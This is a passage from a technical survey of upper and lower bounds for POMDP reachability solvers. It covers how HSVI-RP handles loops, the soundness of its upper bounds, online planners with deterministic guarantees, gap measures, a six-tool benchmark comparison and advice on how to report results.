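| No discounting (HSVI-RP) | [0.782, 0.783] | [0.672, 0.672] |

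On Grid-av 20, γ = 0.99999 gives almost the right answer, but a user could not tell that without already knowing the true value. On Refuel 06, no tested discount factor works. Up to 0.999, the intervals are narrow but exclude the true value of 0.672. Above that, the search gets stuck in loops and the interval is too wide to be useful. All the lower bounds in the table are still valid for reachability.

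### How HSVI-RP handles loops

The last row of the table comes from HSVI-RP, which Ho and colleagues designed for reachability probabilities. It uses no discounting and differs from HSVI in four main ways.

HSVI-RP stores beliefs in a graph instead of a tree. Histories that lead to the same belief share one node, so waiting in the guessing game becomes a loop at a single node instead of an endless branch.

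It also gives a bonus to actions that it has rarely tried. Among the actions whose upper bounds are within 0.1 of the highest, it picks the one with the largest value of

(upper bound of the action) + 0.01 · √N / (1 + Nₐ),

where N is the number of visits to the belief and Nₐ is the number of times it chose the action there. Suppose two actions have the same upper bound, and the program has chosen the first one on all 100 visits. The first action's bonus is then 0.001 and the second's is 0.1, so the program switches to the second. A similar bonus applies to observations. Within a trial, the program also avoids observations that lead back to a belief it has already visited.

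A trial ends when the gap at the current belief is at most 1% of the gap at the start, or when the trial reaches a maximum length. The maximum starts at 200 steps and grows by 10 whenever the bounds have hardly moved over several trials.

The last change deals with upper bounds that get stuck. After every ten trials, HSVI-RP recomputes the upper bounds of the whole graph. It keeps the current upper bounds at the frontier, the beliefs it has reached but not yet expanded. It resets the upper bound of every other belief to the lower bound and runs value iteration, which converges from below to the least fixed point. In the guessing game, the upper bound at the even belief drops from 1 to 0.5, its lower bound. Guessing and waiting are then both worth 0.5, so value iteration leaves the upper bound there and the two bounds meet. A loop can no longer keep an upper bound high by itself, because all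 the value must come from the target or the frontier.

Ho and colleagues name recomputing the whole graph as one of the main bottlenecks, along with updates that involve many alpha-vectors. They suggest that detecting end components during the search could help.

### Does the recomputation give valid upper bounds?

The least fixed point is a valid upper bound because any successful run from a belief in the graph either reaches the target inside the graph or first passes through a frontier belief, whose upper bound is valid. The soundness proof by Ho and colleagues assumes that value iteration has converged to this fixed point. But a real program has to stop after finitely many rounds, and because the estimates rise from below, they may still be too low to be valid upper bounds when it stops.

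Suppose a belief behaves like the middle state of the 0.998 chain, with a frontier belief in place of the goal. If the frontier belief has an upper bound of 1, the correct upper bound for the first belief is 0.5. But if value iteration for the first belief starts from a lower bound of 0 and stops once the estimate changes by less than 0.001, the program records an upper bound of about 0.002. If the frontier belief is certain to lead to the target, the first belief's true value is 0.5 and the recorded bound is false. The mistake can spread because HSVI-RP uses the upper bounds at stored beliefs to bound the value at others.

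This weakness does not show that any published result is wrong, and the reported upper bounds are consistent with the lower bounds that other tools found on the same models. But a narrow interval from HSVI-RP is only as reliable as its stopping rule, just as the result of plain value iteration on an MDP is.

The one-update check from optimistic value iteration would repair this if the program applied it to slightly raised values and kept the frontier values fixed. In the example, the update raises a guess of 0.003 to 0.004, so that guess fails, while 0.5005 passes. After a failure, the program can continue iterating or go back to the previous upper bounds, which are still valid. Smith and Simmons use the same principle to prove that HSVI's upper bounds are valid.

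### Which bound converges

Ho and colleagues prove that the lower bound of HSVI-RP converges to the optimal value if some optimal policy needs only finite memory. This assumption excludes the waiting example, where no policy attains the optimal value. It may be stronger than necessary. If the search eventually covers all beliefs up to any given depth, its lower bound should reach the best n-step value for every n, and these values always converge to the optimal value as n grows.

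The theorem also requires the program to consider every action, however low its upper bound. In the experiments, the program considered only actions whose upper bounds were within 0.1 of the highest, so the proof does not cover the settings that produced the results.

The upper bound has no corresponding theorem. Ho and colleagues say it can be guaranteed to converge in some cases, such as when only finitely many beliefs are reachable. On other POMDPs it never converges, because lowering it would require exploring infinitely many beliefs. In their experiments, it converged quickly on some models and not at all on others.

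### Why positive costs help

Loops are easier to handle when every step has a positive cost. *Goal-HSVI* (Horák, Bosanský and Chatterjee, 2018) adapts HSVI to problems where the aim is to reach a target at the lowest expected total cost. Ordinary HSVI may run forever on such problems, but Goal-HSVI is guaranteed to converge. It also outperformed RTDP-Bel, an older search method, on a set of well-known examples.

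The optimistic bound is now the lower one, because the aim is to minimise. Suppose every move in the two-room game adds 1 to the total being minimised. Each update of the loop then raises the lower bounds, so walking back and forth soon looks worse than taking the exit. With reachability, the loop adds nothing to the total and can look attractive forever.

Positive costs also limit how long a good policy can take. In the maze example from Norman and colleagues, the best policy takes 5.3 moves on average, so at most 5.3% of its runs last 100 moves or more. In general, if a policy has expected cost C and every step costs at least c, a run lasts n steps or more with probability at most C/(cn). If some fallback policy can always reach the target at an expected cost of at most D, ignoring everything after n steps changes the optimal cost by at most CD/(cn). This limit tends to 0 as n grows, so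 both bounds can converge. Goal-HSVI therefore requires that the target be reachable from every state. A reachability problem with dead ends fails this condition, and adding a small cost to each step would change the objective.

### Bounds for planners that act as they go

All these algorithms compute a policy before the system starts. An online planner instead searches ahead from the current belief, takes one action, and searches again after the next observation. Two widely used online planners, POMCP and DESPOT, limit the size of their search trees by sampling possible futures. POMCP's recommendations are guaranteed to be optimal only in the limit of infinitely many simulations, and DESPOT's guarantee holds only with a certain probability.

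Barenboim and Indelman, in *Online POMDP Planning with Anytime Deterministic Guarantees*, show how such a planner can get bounds that are certain to hold. The planner may ignore any states and observations, but it must know the exact probability of each path it has explored. It then assumes the best about all other paths for the upper bound and the worst for the lower bound.

Suppose a policy runs for ten steps and each step earns between −1 and 1. The planner ignores starting states with a total probability of 0.02, which could change the value by at most 0.02 · 10 = 0.2 in either direction. After six steps, it ignores observations with a total probability of 0.05, which could change the value over the remaining four steps by at most 0.05 · 4 = 0.2 in either direction. If the explored paths contribute 3.1, the policy's value is between 2.7 and 3.5. Choosing the action with the highest upper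 bound at every point also gives an upper bound on the optimal value.

The bounds hold however the planner picks its paths, so sampling can guide the search without making the bounds merely probabilistic. However, the planner needs the model's probabilities, while POMCP needs only a simulator. If the planner ignores states as well as observations, the bounds apply only at the current belief, not at later points in the search tree.

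The longer version, *Online POMDP Planning with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees*, tests two variants of POMCP. DB-POMCP searches in the usual way and uses the bounds only to choose the final action. RB-POMCP also uses the upper bounds to guide the search. The average total rewards over 15 steps were:

| Problem | POMCP | DB-POMCP | RB-POMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | −5.59 | −1.05 | 1.53 |
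| RockSample | 5.69 | 7.86 | 8.50 |
| Baby | −12.49 | −12.13 | −11.97 |
| Navigate to Goal | 68.45 | 62.37 | 61.21 |

The bounds helped most on Tiger and RockSample, while plain POMCP was clearly better on Navigate to Goal. The bounds assume the worst and the best about everything unexplored, which makes the search cautious and can be a disadvantage when planning time is short. On Laser Tag, a larger problem, using the bounds to choose the final action did not improve results, even with a horizon of five steps.

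With enough time, the bounds can also prove that an action is optimal. The time RB-POMCP needed to prove this grew roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. DB-POMCP was much less efficient because, under POMCP's usual search rule, the planner soon stops trying actions that look bad, even if their upper bounds are still high. In problems with a fixed number of steps, where the search tree is finite, a planner is certain to find the optimal value in finite time if it always follows the highest upper bound and the widest gap between the bounds, and adds the states with the most unexplored probability.

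## Measuring the gap on benchmark models

To compare solvers on many models, researchers usually reduce each interval [L, U] to a single number. Four measures are common:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Absolute gap | U − L |
| Gap relative to the lower bound | (U − L) / \|L\| |
| Gap relative to the upper bound | (U − L) / \|U\| |
| Share of the initial interval | (U − L) / (U₀ − L₀), where the solver started from [L₀, U₀] |

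The choice of gap measure hardly matters for a probability well away from zero. For example, the interval [0.50, 0.51] has an absolute gap of 0.01, and both relative gaps are about 2%. The measures diverge when the value is close to zero or the rewards are negative.

### Where each measure misleads

| Case | Interval | Absolute gap | Relative to L | Relative to U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare failure | [0.000001, 0.001] | 0.000999 | 99,900% | 99.9% |
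| Same machine, no failure | [0.999, 0.999999] | 0.000999 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Lower bound of zero | [0, 0.000000001] | 0.000000001 | Undefined | 100% |
| Negative reward | [−10, −5] | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Same problem plus 100 | [90, 95] | 5 | 5.6% | 5.3% |

Suppose a machine fails with probability one in a million, and a solver returns the interval in the first row. The absolute gap is below 0.001, so a solver with that target would stop here, although its upper bound is a thousand times the true value. If the machine runs a million times a year, the expected number of failures a year could be anywhere from one to a thousand. The gap relative to the lower bound makes this wide range obvious. The gap relative to the upper bound shows it less clearly, because for a probability it can't exceed 100%. It is 90% when U is ten times L, and 99.9% when U is a thousand times L.

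The relative gap also depends on whether the user computes the probability of an event or of its complement. In the second row, the machine and the uncertainty are the same, but the quantity is the probability that nothing fails, so the relative gap is only 0.1%. For a rare event, the relative gap is informative only if the user computes it for the event itself.

When the lower bound is 0, the gap relative to it is undefined, and the gap relative to the upper bound is 100% for both [0, 0.9] and [0, 0.000000001]. If the true value is 0, more computation cannot raise the lower bound, so a relative stopping rule needs an absolute threshold as a fallback.

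The vertical bars in the formulas keep the relative gaps positive when rewards are negative, but these gaps still depend on where zero lies on the reward scale. If every run ends, adding a payment of 100 at the end changes no decision but cuts the gap relative to the lower bound from 50% to 5.6%. The absolute gap stays at 5, but it depends on the unit and would be 500 if the rewards were in cents instead of euros.

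The share of the initial interval avoids both problems, because the numerator and the denominator change together, but it favors solvers that start with loose bounds. In the guessing game with γ = 0.95, one solver might start from [0, 20] and another from [0, 1]. If both finish with the same bounds, [0.5, 0.95], the first has 2% of its initial interval left and the second has 45%.

None of the four measures shows whether an interval is enough to answer a yes-or-no question. Suppose a robot has to succeed with probability at least 0.6. The interval [0.65, 0.95] has a gap of 0.3, but it shows that some policy meets the requirement. The interval [0.595, 0.605] has a gap of only 0.01, but it doesn't show whether any policy does, because 0.6 lies inside it.

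### Six tools on eleven models

Ho and colleagues compared HSVI-RP with five other tools on eleven POMDPs. The objective was always the maximal probability of reaching a target, without discounting. The tools ran on one processor core with 32 GB of memory and a two-hour time limit.

PRISM and HSVI-RP return both bounds. Storm's belief exploration, PAYNT and SAYNT return lower bounds, and the grid refinement by Bork and colleagues returns upper bounds. The table omits Storm and PAYNT, which SAYNT combines. An asterisk marks a result that Ho and colleagues copied from an earlier paper.

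| Model | States | PRISM | SAYNT (lower) | Grid refinement (upper) | HSVI-RP | HSVI-RP's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nrp 8 | 125 | [0.125, 0.189] | 0.125 | 0.125 | [0.125, 0.125] | under 1 s |
| Crypt 4 | 1,972 | [0.33, 0.77] | 0.33 | 0.33 | [0.33, 0.33] | 15.6 s |
| Rocks 12 | 6,553 | No result | 0.75 | 0.75 | [0.75, 0.75] | 2.8 s |
| Grid-av 4 | 17 | [0.21, 1] | 0.928 | 0.984* | [0.928, 0.928] | under 1 s |
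| Grid-av 10 | 101 | [0, 0.999] | 0.773 | 1 | [0.773, 0.774] | 8 s |
| Grid-av 20 | 401 | No result | 0.667 | 1 | [0.782, 0.783] | 33 s |
| Drone 4-1 | 1,226 | No result | 0.890 | 0.942* | [0.884, 0.957] | 7,200 s |
| Drone 4-2 | 1,226 | No result | 0.971 | 0.974 | [0.964, 0.976] | 7,200 s |
| Refuel 06 | 208 | [0.67, 0.72]* | 0.672 | 0.687 | [0.672, 0.672] | 1.4 s |
| Refuel 08 | 470 | No result | 0.445 | 0.509* | [0.445, 0.446] | 20 s |
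| Refuel 20 | 6,834 | No result | 0.204 | 0.999 | [0.328, 0.999] | 1,356 s |

HSVI-RP reduced the gap to 0.001 or less on eight of the eleven models. PRISM returned no result on six models, and its intervals on the other five were all at least 0.05 wide. SAYNT found an optimal or nearly optimal policy within six minutes on each of Grid-av 4, Grid-av 10, Refuel 06 and Refuel 08. It then ran until the two-hour limit because it had no upper bound to show that it could stop.

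HSVI-RP's upper bounds depend on an inner value iteration that must stop before it fully converges, so it is useful to check them against another method. Grid refinement independently gave the same upper bounds on Nrp 8, Crypt 4 and Rocks 12.

### Which side is loose

PRISM's interval for Crypt 4 is [0.33, 0.77]. The value is 0.33, so the lower bound is exact to the printed precision and the whole gap of 0.44 comes from the upper bound. Taking the midpoint, 0.55, as the best estimate would overstate the value by 0.22. On Grid-av 4, where the value is 0.928, most of PRISM's gap comes from the lower bound. The lower bound of 0.21 accounts for 0.718 of the 0.79 gap, and the upper bound of 1 accounts for the remaining 0.072.

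For Crypt 4, a finer grid or another method for upper bounds would help, but a better policy would not. For Grid-av 4, the policy is the main problem. A user cannot tell from the interval alone which case applies, but can find out by trying to tighten one bound with another tool and seeing whether it moves.

On Grid-av 20, the tools that compute only lower bounds fell well short of the optimum. PAYNT reached 0.524 after 1,156 seconds and SAYNT reached 0.667 after 1,986. Both are valid lower bounds, but a user who saw only these two might think 0.667 was close to the optimum. Because HSVI-RP's lower bound of 0.782 is higher, it proves that PAYNT's policy was at least 0.258 below the optimum and SAYNT's at least 0.115. HSVI-RP's upper bound of 0.783 shows that no policy can do noticeably better than 0.782. The grid refinement could not have shown this because its upper bound was still 1.

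No method closed the gap on Refuel 20. HSVI-RP raised the lower bound from SAYNT's 0.204 to 0.328, but its interval still covers about two thirds of the range from 0 to 1. Storm reached a lower bound of 0.144 and PAYNT 0.018, and neither method for upper bounds got below 0.999. HSVI-RP's result proves that a robot can succeed with probability at least 0.3, which SAYNT's bound could not, but it doesn't determine whether the robot can reach 0.5.

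### Combining bounds from different tools

Two bounds on the same value do not have to come from the same program. If several tools return valid intervals [Lᵢ, Uᵢ], the value lies in

[max Lᵢ, min Uᵢ].

For Drone 4-1, the best lower bound in the comparison is SAYNT's 0.890, and the best upper bound is the grid refinement's 0.942. The gap between them is 0.052, compared with 0.073 for HSVI-RP's own interval, [0.884, 0.957]. If the drone has to reach its target with probability at least 0.95, HSVI-RP's interval leaves open whether any controller can do it, but the upper bound of 0.942 shows that none can.

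The effect is larger on Drone 4-2. SAYNT found a lower bound of 0.971 in 733 seconds and the grid refinement found an upper bound of 0.974 in 44 seconds, so together they bounded the value to within 0.003 in 13 minutes. HSVI-RP's gap was still 0.012 after two hours. Ho and colleagues suspect that large end components keep the upper bounds on the Drone models too high to guide the search.

On the other nine models, this pair of tools never beats HSVI-RP. All three methods agree on Nrp 8, Crypt 4 and Rocks 12, and the pair gives looser bounds than HSVI-RP on the other six, with a gap of 0.333 on Grid-av 20. Finding the best combination therefore requires trying several. Ho and colleagues also see room to combine HSVI-RP and PAYNT more closely. HSVI-RP starts from blind policies, which give a lower bound of 0 on most of these models, and PAYNT could supply a better starting policy within seconds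 or minutes.

Combining bounds is valid only if the tools solve the same model with the same objective, and a shared name does not guarantee this. Rocks 12 has 6,553 states in both studies, but Ho and colleagues maximise a probability, whose value is 0.75, while Bork and colleagues minimise a cost, whose value is 20. Here the numbers are so different that nobody would confuse them. Other differences are harder to spot:

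| Model | State-action pairs in Ho | In Bork | Observations in Ho | In Bork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-av 4 | 62 | 59 | 3 | 4 |
| Refuel 06 | 565 | 574 | 50 | 50 |
| Refuel 08 | 1,431 | 1,446 | 66 | 66 |
| Drone 4-1 | 3,026 | 3,026 | 384 | 384 |

The comparison takes its upper bound of 0.984 for Grid-av 4 from an earlier paper, although Bork and colleagues had published a better bound, 0.94, for a model of the same name. The two versions differ in size, so a user would need to check the model files before using the 0.94 bound. The sizes given for Drone 4-1 match, which suggests that the models are the same but doesn't prove it, because models of equal size can have different probabilities. Bork and colleagues also corrected a modelling error in the Crypt and maze models, so bounds for the original versions may not apply to the corrected ones.

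If the highest lower bound exceeds the lowest upper bound, then the models differ, a tool has a bug, or someone has rounded a number in the wrong direction. Rounding caused this in Bork and colleagues' results for Nrp 8. They list the exact value as 0.12 and PRISM's lower bound as 0.13, which would make PRISM unsound. Ho and colleagues give a third digit, which shows that both numbers are 0.125, rounded once down and once up. Rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up avoids this.

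### Curves over time

A table of final bounds doesn't show how the bounds changed during a run, so Ho and colleagues also plot both of HSVI-RP's bounds against time, with horizontal lines for the other tools' final results. The plot shows the gap at any time limit and which bound is still changing.

Even two points on the curve can show whether extra time is worthwhile. Bork and colleagues ran their refinement with time limits of one minute and 30 minutes. On Refuel 08, the upper bound fell from 0.75 to 0.58 with the longer limit. On Drone 4-1, it was 0.97 with both limits. On both models, the longer run ended early because it ran out of memory.

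When a curve goes flat, the second bound shows whether the search has finished, as in the maze example. HSVI-RP reached its final bounds for Refuel 20 after 1,356 seconds, and the gap of 0.671 at that point means it was stuck or had run out of memory. The ranking of two tools can also change with the time limit, as it did for SARSOP's starting bounds on the Fourth model, so the result of a comparison at a single limit may depend on an arbitrary choice of limit.

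### Memory, languages and settings

Many runs stop because they run out of memory rather than time. The comparison by Ho and colleagues gives both kinds of failure the same label, so readers cannot tell whether PRISM would have solved more models with another two hours or with more memory.

As a rough measure of memory, Ho and colleagues count the beliefs that each tool explored. To reach 0.928 on Grid-av 4, Storm explored 10 million beliefs and HSVI-RP explored 194. On Drone 4-1, the grid refinement explored 14 million and HSVI-RP 51,000. This count omits the alpha-vectors that HSVI-RP also stores. HSVI-RP also spends far more time on each belief. On Drone 4-2, the grid refinement explored 762,000 beliefs in 44 seconds, or about 17,000 per second, while HSVI-RP explored fewer than four per second.

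Running times are harder to compare than bounds because they depend on the machine, the programming language and the programmer's skill, while a valid bound holds regardless of which computer produced it. HSVI-RP is a prototype in Julia, while Storm, PAYNT and SAYNT are mature C++ programs. Ho and colleagues ran the tools on the same processor where possible, but still declined to draw firm conclusions about relative speed.

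The results also depend on each tool's settings. For Storm, Ho and colleagues tried seven configurations per model and reported the best result, and they varied PRISM's grid resolution in the same way. This favours the older tools, because a Storm user who does not know the best configuration in advance would need all seven runs to find it. HSVI-RP used the same parameters throughout, except that on the Drone models it made some choices at random, and the figures for those models are averages over ten runs. Averaging valid lower bounds gives a valid lower bound, and likewise for upper bounds, but the highest lower bound and lowest upper bound from the ten runs would give an interval at least as narrow.

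Results for the same tool can differ between studies even when the running times are similar. In its developers' experiments, SAYNT found a lower bound of 0.24 for Refuel 20 within 15 minutes. In the later comparison, it needed slightly longer to reach 0.204 and did not improve further. The cause could be the machine, the settings or a small difference between the models.

### How the choice of models shapes the result

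The number of states is a poor predictor of how hard a POMDP is. Bork and colleagues call it "not at all a proxy for the difficulty of verification", and the two Drone models support this. Both have 1,226 states and 3,026 state-action pairs, and they differ only in how far the drone can see. HSVI-RP's gap is 0.073 when the drone sees one cell ahead and 0.012 when it sees two.

Whether the decision-maker can have infinitely many beliefs often matters more. In one version of Grid-av 4, every move succeeds, only 9,016 beliefs can arise, and Storm finds the exact value in less than a second. In another, each move fails with probability 0.1. The model still has 17 states but now has infinitely many possible beliefs, and the grid refinement ran out of memory with the upper bound at 0.94.

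All the POMDPs that Norman and colleagues originally used to test PRISM have finitely many reachable beliefs, so a tool could do well on them by building the exact belief MDP. Partly for this reason, Bork and colleagues added the Drone, Refuel and Rocks models and unreliable movement. Small changes can matter even among the easier models. Norman and colleagues' original maze has 11 locations, and a grid of 19 beliefs gives exact bounds, but after adding three locations they needed 501 beliefs.

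The eleven models in the comparison are not a broad sample either. Eight are variants of three navigation problems on a grid, and Rocks 12 is also about a moving robot, so an average over the eleven would mostly measure performance on grids. Ho and colleagues created Grid-av 10 and Grid-av 20 themselves by enlarging an existing model, and HSVI-RP has some of its largest advantages on these two. The results aren't wrong for that reason, but developers naturally think of problems that suit their tool. None of the eleven models has a reward or cost objective, so the comparison doesn't test performance on those objectives.

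### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers have extended lower-bound methods more than upper-bound methods. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) train a neural network on simulated runs of a known POMDP and extract a finite-state controller that imitates it. They evaluate the controller exactly with Storm, which gives a lower bound. They report that their method outperforms earlier solvers on models with large state spaces. Without an upper bound, it is unclear how much room for improvement remains on those models.

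*Synthesizing POMDP Policies* measures success by whether a tool finds a controller that meets a given requirement. This suits an engineer with a fixed requirement, but a successful search gives only a lower bound on the optimal value, and a failed search gives no bound. The paper recommends running its method alongside others, which fits the mixed results in the six-tool comparison.

Some papers use "bound" for something weaker than a proved bound. *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (2025) estimates an upper and a lower bound by simulating the current controller. If a simulated run reaches a part of the controller with too few visits, the program uses an optimistic value for the upper estimate and a pessimistic one for the lower. As the controller fills out and the number of simulations grows, both estimates approach the controller's value, which may be below the optimum. If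 the controller's value is 0.5 and the optimum is 0.9, both estimates can converge to about 0.5. The paper states that it does not guarantee bounds on the optimal value, but in a table of results its estimates would look just like a proved interval.

Storm's two bounds agree for the fruit-picking game of Volk and colleagues. The game has 22,469 states, more than three times as many as Refuel 20, but its belief MDP is simple. It also shows why results should be reported with the solver's precision. When Volk and colleagues relax the precision from the default of 10⁻⁶ to 0.1, Storm returns 0.5815 instead of 0.6314 for the fully observable version. The difference is within the permitted error, but a reader who saw only the four digits would assume far more accuracy.

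None of these papers gives a new guaranteed upper bound for the eleven models, so they do not lower the upper end of the interval for Refuel 20.

### What to report

A reader who wants to check a two-sided result, or combine it with another, needs to know:

- the exact model file and its parameters, with the number of states, state-action pairs and observations
- the objective, including whether it is a maximum or a minimum and whether there is a discount factor or a step limit
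- both bounds, with the lower one rounded down and the upper one rounded up, and not just the gap between them
- for each bound, whether it is proved, holds with a stated confidence or is only an estimate, and the precision of the numerical solver behind it
- when each bound reached its final value, and whether the run ended because of the target precision, the time limit or the memory limit
- the machine, the settings tried and the number of runs, and whether the figures are averages or the best results.

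For the combined result on Drone 4-1, such a report could read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Drone 4-1: 1,226 states, 3,026 state-action pairs, 384 observations |
| Objective | Maximal probability of reaching the target without hitting the obstacle; no discounting, no step limit |
| Interval | [0.889, 0.943], allowing for rounding in the published figures 0.890 and 0.942 |
| Lower bound | Value of a controller found by SAYNT in 427 seconds; one core, 32 GB, two-hour limit |
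| Upper bound | Grid refinement, 1,270 seconds; copied from an earlier paper |
| Still to check | Whether both tools used the same model file |
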